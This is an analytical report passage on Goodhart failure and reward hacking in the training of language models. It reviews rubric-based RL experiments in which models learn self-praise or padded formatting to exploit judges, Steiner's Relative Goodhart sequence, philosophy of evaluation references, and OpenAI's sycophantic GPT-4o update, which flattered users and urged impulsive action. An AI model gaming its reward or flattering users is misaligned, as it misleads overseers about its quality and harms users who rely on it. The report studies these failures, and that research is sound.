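*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this with a bias of known size. Its proxy adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer has a chosen trait, such as praising itself or using certain words. The gap between the proxy and the ordinary score is always 0.5 times the share of answers with the trait. In six of eight settings, the trait spread during training, and the proxy score kept rising while the ordinary score leveled off or fell. In the other two, the trait did not spread and no hacking appeared.

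In this experiment the proxy is biased, so the divergence is real hacking relative to the ordinary judge. But the arithmetic is the same when the reference is biased, as long as training spreads the trait for some other reason. The experiment also suggests that a reference can hide a decline. A model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, it scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to exploit.

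*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its test cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy's outputs. Certain traits did become more common in those outputs during its runs. Late answers from the models trained without dropout were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science all of them reached the maximum length. It remains unclear whether the gold judge marked such answers down more than they deserved.

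Judges differ in their preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of equally good answers, one about 2.8 times as long as the other. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to 1 (always prefers the longer), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier relative of the gold judge, scored −0.12. However, Claude Sonnet 4 also strongly preferred answers with headers and lists to plain prose, which would tend to hide a decline in these runs rather than create one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias among 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns against assuming that this holds for other tasks or rubrics.

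Both of those studies had judges compare pairs of answers, whereas the gold judge in *Rubric Dropout* gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so its general taste has less influence. A bias would have to be very large to explain the 22-point fall in science. The three-point fall in medicine is less certain, because a mild bias could produce it and because the peak of 31.2 percent, the best of about 30 evaluations, is probably partly luck.

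If Goodhart failure is defined relative to a gold judge, that judge's tastes are part of the reference, and the divergence is a failure relative to that judge whatever caused it. The fixed-bias argument is needed only for the stronger claim that the answers got worse. Using judges with different tastes can help support that claim. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison without the rubric, each of the three panel judges separately preferred the original medical model, on 68 to 73 percent of questions. This makes it less likely that one judge's taste explains the result, though all three had the same instructions to value conciseness.

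### A signal from the model itself

Because a panel of leading models is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that uses only the model being trained. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate the probability that the same model gives each answer with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) without the rubric, minus the average with it. If these are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap approaches zero as the model becomes more likely to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as with it.

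The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four training runs. A high correlation is expected in the runs with the strong judge, since both curves rose for most of training. The runs with the weak judge are more informative because the gap stopped closing partway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising. Developers could use this as a sign to stop training.

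Calculating the gap requires no outside judge, but it does require a reference, which is the model's own behavior when it can see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel mark the answers to check that this was a good target. In medicine, answers that the model wrote with the rubric in view scored between 0.75 and 0.83, while those it wrote without it never averaged above 0.38. The panel therefore provides the evidence that the target is worth approaching and that the gap peaks at the right time, so anyone who doubted the panel would need another reason to trust the gap.

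The gap also depends on the rubric, so it cannot reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

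## The argument for comparing models of human values only with each other

Mahmoud and colleagues do not call their panel ground truth, because judges make mistakes. In *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), a sequence of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Charlie Steiner gives a more radical reason to avoid the term. He argues that people have no single true set of values for a judge to be mistaken about.

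Steiner writes about value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want and then acts on it. The system's model of human values is a proxy, so the usual Goodhart arguments suggest that optimizing it will magnify any errors in it. Steiner set out to write about designs that avoid this problem, but came to think he was asking the wrong question, because it assumed a fixed set of values for the model to match.

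### Why a person has no single value function

People are physical systems, and nobody can observe a value function directly in a brain. Anyone who infers a person's values has to decide what counts as part of the person, how to get from behavior to preferences, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the result to unfamiliar situations. Different decisions produce different values from the same data. Steiner gives the example of a reluctant addict, who can be modeled as wanting heroin or as not wanting it. The two models can agree about everything he has said and done.

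People also switch between models in ordinary speech. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he is thinking of dancing as one part of a day, like taking the bus, but when he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds.

Some models are still better than others. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to someone helps predict what they do across many situations. He suggests scoring a model by how much behavior it predicts, minus a penalty for complexity. The model must also describe the person as an agent with beliefs, desires and limitations. Without that requirement, a complete physical description might score highest, and the person's only "preference" would be to obey the laws of physics.

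Sometimes nearly all competent models of human values agree. Trainers once rewarded dolphins with fish for each piece of trash they removed from a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it into smaller pieces. Any useful model of the trainers includes a desire for a clean pool. When OpenAI trained an AI to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, the boat went in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. Its programmers clearly wanted it to race. Steiner thinks that most familiar examples of Goodhart's law are like these, and that talking about true values does no harm in such cases. But people have no comparably clear preferences about how to rearrange a galaxy, and models that agree in these cases may disagree about that.

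### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner uses "Absolute Goodhart" for the usual comparison between a proxy and true values. "Relative Goodhart" instead compares one model of a person's values with "other models, especially those we find obvious when doing verbal reasoning". He then restates three of the mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish.

| Mechanism | Absolute Goodhart | Relative Goodhart |
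|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy score also selects for noise, so true value falls short of the score. | Choosing a high score on one model also selects for whatever only that model favors, so other models give lower scores. |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy scores occur in unusual states, where the proxy and true value come apart. | Extreme scores on one model occur in unusual states, where models that used to agree come apart. |
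| Causal | An action can raise the proxy without affecting the true value that normally causes it to rise. | An action can satisfy a preference in one model without affecting the related preference that normally causes it to be satisfied. |

For the causal case, suppose that in one model a woman wants to hear her friends laugh, and in another she wants them to be happy. Normally their happiness causes the laughter. Giving them laughing gas would satisfy the first preference and do little for the second. Steiner adds a related case, in which two models describe the same preferences at different levels of detail and an action changes the detailed description but not the coarse one.

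In this report's terms, this is a relativized definition with several references instead of one. Unlike a definition that accepts any named judge, it requires the references to be reasonable models of the person. But Steiner doesn't say how many of the other models must score the outcome badly before it counts as a failure, so the verdict is unclear if half of them approve.

He sees a large practical advantage in the change. Nobody can compare a model with true values that are unknown, but when researchers compare models with one another, "nothing there is unknowable". This is too optimistic as it stands, because researchers must first decide which models are reasonable, and they must also translate between models that describe the world in different terms. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the sequence, lists the translation problem as unsolved.

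### Failures that the relative version adds

Relative Goodhart also draws attention to kinds of bad behavior that are hard to describe as missing a target. All involve what Steiner calls meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how others should work out what they want. These include how people want to be modeled, which of their desires they endorse, and how they want conflicts between those desires settled.

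An AI can model people in a way they reject. Suppose developers train a system to predict when people will press a "like" button. The most accurate model may represent only button-pressing and treat tricking someone into pressing the button as being as good as pleasing them. A model of people as fallible agents may predict the presses less well, but it can represent the difference between a good outcome and one that someone has labeled good. People would presumably want the system to use the second model, even if it is less accurate.

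An AI can also settle conflicts between preferences badly. Steiner imagines a system that breaks every apparent tie between human moral intuitions by choosing whatever leads to more paperclips. No single decision would go against a clear preference, but the policy as a whole seems wrong. Given that Steiner likes both dancing and sugar, a less exotic system might arrange for him to stay at home eating sugar forever.

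Finally, an AI can push the world into a state where models of human preferences no longer agree. Steiner compares a preference to the ideal gas law, which is useful within a certain range and isn't meant to apply outside it. He calls the range where a preference applies its domain of validity. One way to find the edge of this domain is to build many similar models and see where they start to diverge. He thinks most people would prefer to keep the world inside the domain.

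### Ten models of a meal

Steiner illustrates that last preference with a system looking for someone's ideal meal. The system has ten models of her taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. For comparison, suppose all ten rate an ordinary dinner 8. Which meal the system chooses depends on how it combines the ratings.

| Rule | Strange meal | Ordinary dinner |
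|---|---|---|
| Average | 101.8 | 8 |
| Median | 2 | 8 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 8 |
| Average minus one-third of the standard deviation | 2 | 8 |

Only the plain average favors the strange meal. Steiner says that averaging would be correct if one of the models were true and the system did not know which. The system should then update each model's probability on the evidence and weight the ratings by those probabilities. If there is no true model, the system has no such uncertainty to average over. It can give more weight to pessimistic models or subtract points for disagreement, because that is how the person wants it to treat her.

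Part of the problem is the scale. If the system lowered every rating above 10 to 10, the strange meal would average 2.8 and lose under all four rules. Averaging makes sense only if a point means the same thing in every model, and a rating of 1,000 out of 10 suggests that it doesn't. Someone who believes in true values could object to the average for this reason alone.

Realists have other reasons for caution. They don't have to weight all ten models equally, and an absurd rating is itself evidence that a model has stopped working. The ordinary dinner wins if the tenth model has less than about a 0.6 percent chance of being right. But this defense is fragile, because the higher the tenth model's rating, the lower that chance must be. At a rating of one million, it would have to be below about 0.0006 percent.

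A stronger defense came up in the comments on the third post. Steiner had written that choosing the option with the highest estimated rating leads to predictable mistakes, because high estimates tend to be overestimates. A commenter replied that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the highest one is still the best choice, even if it disappoints. Steiner agreed, but noted that the noise usually varies. Models fitted to the same data tend to agree near that data and diverge far from it. Someone with a probability distribution over models should therefore discount estimates more heavily far from the data, which means staying close to it.

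Suppose the true ratings of meals average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the system treats its ten models as independent, unbiased measurements of the true rating. The strange meal's average of 101.8 then has a standard error of about 100. The usual formula for combining a noisy measurement with prior knowledge gives a best estimate of about 5.04 for that meal, while the estimate for the ordinary dinner stays at 8. This calculation assumes that each meal has a true rating, and it favors the same dinner as Steiner's cautious rules.

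If evidence showed that the tenth model was right, a realist ought to serve the strange meal. Such evidence could not change Steiner's advice, because he denies that there is any such fact to discover. He writes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that the idea of human preferences breaks down in the strange states where the models disagree, and that no "indescribable heavenworld" is hiding there.

Denying that a true model exists does not by itself justify caution, though, because someone could deny it and still average the ratings. The case for caution rests on the meta-preference, which a realist could count among a person's true values. The meal example is therefore a better argument for cautious aggregation than for giving up the idea of true values.

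### Objections from the discussion

One commenter on the first post said that Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer. The commenter argued that Steiner's list of modeling decisions did not rule out a description of a person's goals that would predict her behavior well enough. Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against the naive assumption that people have a utility function that can be used to check an AI's results. The commenter thought this still did not distinguish "wrong" from "too difficult to apply", and Steiner accepted that he needed to state his claim more clearly.

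The objection succeeds against the list. The reluctant addict is a better argument, because the two models of him could fit all the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help us choose between them. *Goodhart: Endgame* argues that if complete knowledge of a brain still leaves room for different inferences about what its owner wants, then the feeling that there is one right answer is no basis for building a value learner. A realist can reply that some further principle, such as simplicity, might settle the matter, but Steiner would ask why that principle is the right one.

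The same commenter defended assuming true values in order to prove impossibility. A proof that proxies fail is stronger if it grants the most favorable conditions, which include having a definite target. Without true values, the commenter said, the difficulty gets worse or at least changes. This is a good defense of theorems that show how optimization can go wrong. But Steiner objected to using Goodhart's law to design solutions, and a proof that a system cannot hit an exact point does not show that it cannot land in a wider region. *Goodhart: Endgame* sets the easier goal of landing "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule is similar, since it protects every reward function within a given angle of the proxy.

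Another commenter saw no problem in preferences that vary with circumstances. A person might want apples in the environment where humans evolved and Doritos in a modern one. An AI could check which environment she was in before feeding her, provided that her preferences were coherent both within each environment and among environments. Steiner rejected the first condition, saying that people act irrationally even within a single environment. He argued that small local utility functions can be combined into a large one only if people behave like utility maximizers at some level. He conceded that trying to infer utility functions better was a legitimate response.

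In a separate exchange, a critic told Steiner that values may look messy only because nobody has found the right concept for them. What makes a nail valuable is complicated, the critic said, but a competitive market in which manufacturers have reputations will reliably produce valuable nails, and economists can describe such a market with clean mathematics. Steiner replied that such a proxy works only in a small bubble around the present world. The critic answered that the theory also covers when markets fail. A third participant sided with Steiner, arguing that deciding which of someone's inconsistent preferences an AI should act on is partly a question about what the AI ought to do. Better concepts might explain where those preferences came from without answering that question.

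Steiner advises staying where the models agree, but a commenter on the last post observed that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Caution also limits what a system can achieve. Steiner discusses quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of ordinary plans instead of searching for the very best plan. Choosing from the top 1 percent is a KL divergence of only about 4.6 nats from ordinary planning, which he considers too weak for problems that people find hard.

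### Modeling people as they want to be modeled

Steiner wants an AI to model people the way they want to be modeled, but the AI needs a model of them to find out what they want. He acknowledges this in *Goodhart: Endgame*: "This is self-referential. I think that's acceptable." He also grants that the values a system ends up with depend on where it starts. Its designers must at least decide that it should learn from humans and not, for example, from evolution.

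In the addict's case, the result depends on the system's starting point. If the system initially treats his drug use as the best evidence of what he wants, it may dismiss his regrets as noise, including his request that it ignore his cravings. If it instead starts by trusting what he says, it will honor the request and treat the cravings as an illness. Either model could then pass the test of approval, because the test uses the addict as that model represents him. The test rules out some models, but more than one may remain.

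Steiner doesn't see this as an objection, because he never promised a unique answer. In the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, he credits three ideas more to Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, than to himself: that human preferences are underdefined, that this explains a less obvious part of Goodhart's law, and that people may simply pick a resolution that seems good to them. He is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in new techniques that could learn the whole structure of such models. A commenter suggested that Armstrong wants to end with a utility function because a system that maximizes one has no reason to change its own goals.

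Steiner later rewrote the sequence thoroughly but kept its main claim, that making the world extremely good under one interpretation of human values is often bad under others. One reader who endorsed the new version compared value learning to research in a soft science, where careful investigators trust a model only within the range that experiments have supported. A realist about human values could follow this advice equally well.

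*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects an assumption that Steiner keeps, that preferences adequately represent human values. It argues that preferences leave out much of what those values mean. Relative Goodhart compares different models of what a person prefers, so if preferences are inadequate in this way, all of those models could agree about an outcome and still omit the same part of the person's values.

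## What authority the verdict of a chosen reference has

The statement that optimizing a proxy lowered the average score on R is about two policies and two functions. It gives people a reason to act only if R matters in some way. If R counts the commas in an answer, a developer can accept the finding and ignore it. The developer in the three-output example, whose two references disagree, still needs a reason to care about either verdict.

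### Three ways a reference can matter

A reader may simply endorse the reference evaluator R. Suppose the editor of a medical website wants short answers and has chosen a judge that penalizes length. If that judge's scores fall with a new model, she has a reason to reject the model. An editor who wants every possibility covered has no such reason, although both can agree that the scores fell. Because the reason depends on endorsing R, a researcher can publish the finding without defending R and let each reader decide whether to endorse it. But anyone who acts on the finding has to make that decision.

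R's verdict may instead be evidence about something beyond R. School officials who study NAEP scores, for example, mostly care about how much mathematics pupils know. How much the verdict should count then depends on how well R tracks that other thing on the outputs in question. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that training improved or worsened her model, and that a panel reports a decline for 90 percent of worsened models and 20 percent of improved ones. A reported decline then raises the probability that her model got worse to about 82 percent. If optimized outputs fool the panel, so that it reports a decline for only 30 percent of worsened models, the same report raises the probability to only 60 percent.

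R's verdict can be evidence of something other than a true reward. For example, the scores from a panel of language models can be evidence of what physicians would say, which a developer may want to know because she endorses the physicians' judgment. But if the physicians then grade the same answers themselves, the panel's scores no longer matter to her.

Finally, R may have the right to decide. A company and its customer might agree that a new model ships only if a named panel prefers it to the current one. If the panel prefers the current model, an engineer who disagrees still has a reason to hold the new one back, because her company agreed to accept the panel's choice.

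| Source of authority | Who has a reason to act | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | People who endorse R | Withdrawing the endorsement |
| Evidence | People who care about whatever R tracks | Better evidence, or signs that R tracks it poorly on these outputs |
| Right to decide | People bound by the arrangement | An end to the arrangement, or a breach of its rules |

The same panel can have all three kinds of authority, which makes them easy to confuse. But the organizers of a benchmark may give a judge final authority over the rankings even though its scores are poor evidence of quality.

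### Final rulings and infallible ones

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a final decision from an infallible one in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was answering theorists who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is. The distinction can seem pedantic because calling a supreme court's decision wrong changes nobody's legal rights.

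Hart explains the distinction with a game. At first the players apply the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings nobody may challenge. For the purposes of the game, the score is now what the scorer says it is, but the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk or dishonest scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

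In a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. This scorer cannot make a mistake, because no score is correct independently of that choice. A player who states the score in this game can only be predicting what the scorer will announce, whereas in an ordinary game she would be applying the same rule as the scorer, but without official standing.

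Experiments on proxies can resemble either game. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment was a case of scorer's discretion, because the gold model's scores alone determined whether a proxy's predictions were right. Mahmoud and colleagues' study resembles the other game, because its judges applied written rubrics. If a criterion requires three symptoms, a judge that accepts two has made a mistake, even if a whole panel agrees with it.

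gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to answers that did not do the task. Those scores were wrong if the reference was its written instructions, but not if the reference was whatever scores it gave.

Some rulings are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Hart says that rules have an "open texture": they have a core of settled meaning but leave some cases to the scorer's choice. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* reads him as accepting that judges have discretion in such cases while denying that all their work is scorer's discretion. It is usually clear whether an answer lists three symptoms, but often unclear whether it is empathetic, so a judge grading empathy makes more choices and fewer outright mistakes.

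One game can also turn into the other. Players can tolerate occasional wrong rulings, but Hart says that if they become frequent and the players keep accepting them, the players are no longer playing cricket. A benchmark would change in the same way if its users learned that the judge regularly ignored the rubric and they kept treating the judge's scores as the results.

### Procedures with and without an independent standard

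In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) classifies procedures by whether the right result can be defined independently of the procedure and, if so, whether the procedure guarantees it. When people divide a cake, the fair result is equal shares, and they can reliably get it by having the person who cuts take the last piece. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offense, but no set of rules guarantees this. Gambling is pure procedural justice. If people make a series of fair, voluntary bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it is, because there is no independent standard for the right distribution.

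A panel that checks medical answers for false claims is like a trial, because whether two drugs interact does not depend on what the panel thinks. A story contest decided by readers' votes is more like gambling, because the votes determine the winner even if there is a fact about which story is best and the readers are wrong about it.

According to Rawls, a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry out the procedure. Two gamblers who start with $50 each could end up with $90 and $10 after fair bets. If one steals $40 from the other, the distribution is the same, but it isn't fair. This requirement matters for references that imitate people. The verdicts of Raychev and colleagues' gold judge may be good evidence of how Reddit readers would vote on new stories, but contest organizers who promise a vote cannot substitute a prediction for it.

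Neither a pure procedure nor scorer's discretion has an independent standard for the result, but the result of a pure procedure can be challenged if the procedure was run unfairly. A gambler can object that the dice were loaded. A developer who lets a panel's preference decide, without claiming that the preference is correct, can object that the judges always saw the new model's answer first or knew which answer was the new model's.

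### When any function can be a reference

An obvious objection to relativized definitions is that they make failure too easy to establish. Every training run that changes a policy makes at least one output less likely. If a reference scores that output 1 and every other output 0, the policy's average score on that reference will fall. If the proxy rose, the run has failed relative to this reference, even if everyone is happy with the new model.

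Reporting only that a proxy failed relative to something is pointless. But a relativized definition requires a named reference, and most claims about a named reference are not trivial. Similarly, nearly every city is north of somewhere, but saying that Oslo is north of Paris is still informative.

Even when researchers name their reference, its verdict is weak evidence if they chose it after seeing the results. Suppose the scores from twenty unrelated references each have a 10 percent chance of falling during a run. The chance that at least one falls is about 88 percent, so a researcher who reported only a score that fell would mislead readers. She can avoid this by naming the reference before training.

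However, naming a reference does not give it authority. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) looks for proxy failure in fields from economics to ecology, and describes a "regulator" that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. In Hanoi in 1902, for example, French officials wanted fewer rats and paid residents for each tail they delivered. Tailless rats soon appeared, and some residents began to breed rats for the bounty.

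A regulator in this sense need not be a person or aware of any goal. For example, a peahen may choose a mate by his plumage as if she were trying to have healthy offspring. John and colleagues attribute that goal to her because it helps explain her behavior.

The journal published the article with 20 commentaries, several of which disputed such attributions. John and colleagues replied to all of them. According to their reply, Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal is to maximize her offspring's fitness, which depends on the peacock's plumage because attractive sons find mates. On that view, choosing by plumage is not a failure. Pernu wanted the theory to avoid human-sounding talk of goals and remarked that in addiction, "from the perspective of the dopamine system there's a success". Bartlett, by contrast, complained that the article made too little of goal-directed behavior in evolution.

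John and colleagues reply that there is no single correct goal. Proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent someone has assigned, and a failure at one level can be a success at another. They argue that this flexibility lets biologists explain differences in fitness that they would miss if they looked only at mating success. Suppose a predator on one island eats the peacocks with the largest tails, while on a neighboring island tails keep growing. The first population will waste less energy on display and, other things being equal, will have greater average fitness.

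The choice of reference can guarantee success as easily as failure. John and colleagues mention economists who treat whatever an addict does as what he prefers. If his behavior is also the standard for judging it, he cannot fail, however ill he becomes. John and colleagues' own account requires only that people do not automatically equate what someone does with what he wants.

But a goal that helps explain a system is not necessarily one that anybody should serve. Discussing companies that profit from selling addictive products, John and colleagues say that profit should arguably be subordinate to the goals of individual people. Here they endorse one goal over another, which does not follow from their definition, since it allows profit as a goal. They do so again in reply to Fernández-Dols, who had blamed unattainable abstract goals rather than their proxies. They say that people who deem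 a goal worthy should improve its proxies, but that some goals, such as recreating France in colonial Vietnam, are worth abandoning. Their position is consistent as long as readers keep the description of failure relative to a goal separate from the endorsement of a goal.

### Reasons for endorsing a reference

If endorsement gives a reference its authority, a critic can ask what justifies the endorsement. The editor of the medical website endorses a judge that penalizes length, because patients skim long answers. The critic can ask why it matters whether patients read the whole answer, and then question the editor's reply. A realist may say that only a true standard can end such questions, so the editor must have been relying on one from the start.

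The editor could try to end the questions by showing that her preferences are coherent. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, she chooses as if she were maximizing some utility function. Neth objects that this provides "extremely thin normative guidance", because the axioms do not limit what the function can be. An AI system could satisfy them and still kill everyone. Coherence helps just as little in choosing a reference, because reversing the sign of every score produces an equally coherent reference that ranks the worst answer first.

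A developer could also give some panel the last word. Hart notes that a game can let players appeal to a higher authority, but that the appeals must eventually end in a judgment by fallible people. If the developer adds judges to check other judges, she too will have to stop at a final panel that can be wrong. That panel's verdict settles what she will do, but it doesn't show that she was right to trust the panel.

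A better reply is that the editor does not have to justify everything at once. She can defend her choice of judge with other claims she accepts, for instance that patients who skim may miss a warning and come to harm. If someone challenges one of these claims, she can defend it with the rest. Realists must do the same. Someone who claims that a certain function is the true objective must support that claim with other judgments, which a critic can also question. The realist believes that these questions have correct answers, but she can't work out the answers from that belief alone.

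This reply depends on the editor having other values to appeal to, but a metric can weaken those values. Ainslie, another commentator on John and colleagues, wrote that a proxy may become a goal in its own right. Ainslie suggests the example of money, which many people first needed to live and now pursue for its own sake.

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's European vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends would not go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen calls it "value capture" when a person with rich and subtle values enters a social environment that presents simplified, typically quantified versions of them, and those versions come to dominate her practical reasoning. He thinks people are vulnerable to this because clear values have an advantage over subtle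 ones, both in private thought and in public justification.

Judged by step count, the vacation may have been a great success. If the friends endorsed step count as the measure of a good vacation, that verdict would have authority for them. Yet their endorsement seems to have less weight than the medical editor's, and Nguyen's account may explain why. Nguyen excludes cases in which people use a metric "under full reflective control", meaning they select, monitor and adapt it in light of their richer values. A woman who counts steps to stay healthy but ignores the count on the night of the opera is in control of it. If the count had replaced her values, she could no longer use them to check it.

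Nguyen objects that captured people outsource their deliberation about what to value, and so stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience. In a talk abstract on Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium* page, he adds that the metrics they adopt usually serve an outside interest, such as a large institution's interest in bureaucratic management.

Neth explains the harm of value capture as proxy failure relative to a person's true values. A relativized version could use the person's values before the capture as the reference. But people change their values for good reasons too, as when someone learns to love opera, and her earlier indifference is then a poor standard for judging the change. A captured person's earlier values may also have been incomplete. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen extends the term "value capture"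 to people whose values are still becoming rich and subtle when the metric takes over.

A more useful test is whether the person who endorses a reference can say what would make her give it up. The editor passes if, for example, she can say that she would drop the length penalty on finding that shorter answers leave out warnings.

### Correcting a reference

People sometimes say they have corrected a reference, which suggests that it was wrong about something. If the reference is simply the standard, it cannot be wrong, so they can only replace it.

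Some corrections are easy to explain: an answer key that gives 7 × 8 as 54 is wrong about arithmetic, and a judge that misreads a rubric is wrong about the rubric, as Hart's scorer can be wrong about the scoring rule. Changing the rule itself is harder to explain. Suppose physicians write a rubric that rewards only completeness, read the long answers a model learns to give, and then add a penalty for length. The judge applied the first rubric perfectly, so any mistake was in the rubric.

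A realist would say that the first rubric was wrong about what makes a medical answer good, and would have been wrong even if nobody had noticed. Richardson (2024), in *Value Magnetism*, makes a related argument against the view that people's own goals, interests and purposes determine which concepts they ought to use. Richardson objects that this view cannot make sense of disputes whose resolution depends on factors partly independent of people's values. By analogy, two physicians who disagree about the length penalty seem to be arguing about which of them is right, not just reporting different goals.

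On a constructivist account, a reference is wrong when the people who use it would reject its verdict after reflection, for instance after reading the outputs and hearing objections. The first rubric was wrong because the physicians rejected the high scores once they had read the long answers. Hart describes legal standards similarly. They exist only because judges in general accept and use them, yet each new judge finds them already in place and can fail to follow them. Rawls, in *Justice As Fairness*, likewise seeks a public conception of justice that does not depend on claims to universal truth. Neither was writing about metrics, but both describe standards that a person can get wrong, without claiming that those standards hold independently of everyone.

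In practice, the realist and the constructivist would correct a reference in much the same way, by reading outputs, looking for objections and revising. They disagree about whether people who have reflected as well as anyone could, and still approve of a verdict, might all be wrong. The realist thinks they might, while the constructivist thinks there is no further fact for them to be wrong about.

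This disagreement matters because of value capture. The two friends with Fitbits might think carefully and still prefer steps to opera. A constructivist can reply that reflection influenced by the metric does not count. She must then say what kind does, and a realist will suspect her of choosing conditions that lead to the answers she already believes are true. She can defer to the users' own views about good reflection, as Steiner does with meta-preferences, but this will not help if the metric has shaped those views too.

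The constructivist account also gives up an attractive feature of relativized definitions, that researchers can measure everything the definitions mention. Nobody can directly measure what people would say after ideal reflection. If correcting a reference means bringing it closer to this reflective verdict, the current reference is only evidence of the verdict, and optimizing for it can cause Goodhart failure relative to the verdict. The constructivist then has an unobserved target, as the realist does, but hers depends on people's judgments, so she can learn something about it by showing them the outputs.

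Both accounts must also distinguish correcting a reference from changing it for convenience. Neth discusses skeptics who, whenever an AI system beats a benchmark, say that the benchmark was not what they meant by intelligence. Critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks this is often reasonable, because a benchmark is a proxy for intelligence, and people should update a proxy when they discover how a system can pass it without general intelligence. This defense works when the skeptics can name a flaw in the benchmark that would have been a fair criticism before any system passed it. If they would reject any benchmark that an AI system passed, they are playing scorer's discretion.

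### A committee with no common goal

Reflection does not always reduce disagreement. Manheim (2018) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Goodhart's argument assumes a coherent, well-understood goal, which a committee may not have. If its members want incompatible things, there may be no metric that serves them all, and a compromise that ignores the conflict can create incoherent incentives. Manheim sees this problem in education, where people want students to have satisfying lives, be prepared for the future job market, be curious and become informed citizens. These aims often conflict, and those who set priorities seldom discuss them.

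Suppose three committee members rank three versions of a model, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, one ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the committee prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Whichever version it releases, a majority would have preferred another. The committee has no overall ranking that a judge's scores could be evidence of, and no member endorses the majority's circular preferences.

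The committee can still give a procedure the right to decide. Its members might agree to vote on X against Y and then on the winner against Z, in which case Z would win. If they voted on Y against Z first and then on the winner against X, X would win. Members who agreed to the first order have a reason to accept Z, but Z's victory is no evidence that it serves the committee better than X does.

Manheim recommends structured discussion, which can clarify the goals, followed by compromise where necessary. He suggests looking for an acceptable solution instead of an optimal one, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. For example, one member might set a minimum for accuracy, another for brevity and another for warmth, and a model would fail if it missed any of the three. The members would not have to agree on how to trade accuracy against warmth, and each could endorse the combined standard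 for her own reasons. If no feasible model meets all three minimums, the committee may do better without a metric, since Manheim thinks using an incoherent one is often worse than doing nothing.

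## Whether practitioners need more than a named reference

Companies that train AI models have to act on their measurements even when the measurements disagree. In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Users who tried the update liked it, but some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days.

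### An update that users liked

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

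Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on sets of test questions, which it treats as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, and an A/B test compares how a small number of users respond to different versions. This time the model did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI sided with the users and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

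The A/B test was a weak check because it partly repeated the proxy. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. It also covered side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but a user who enjoys flattery will probably choose the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison. The update was a success relative to the ratings users gave during the test.

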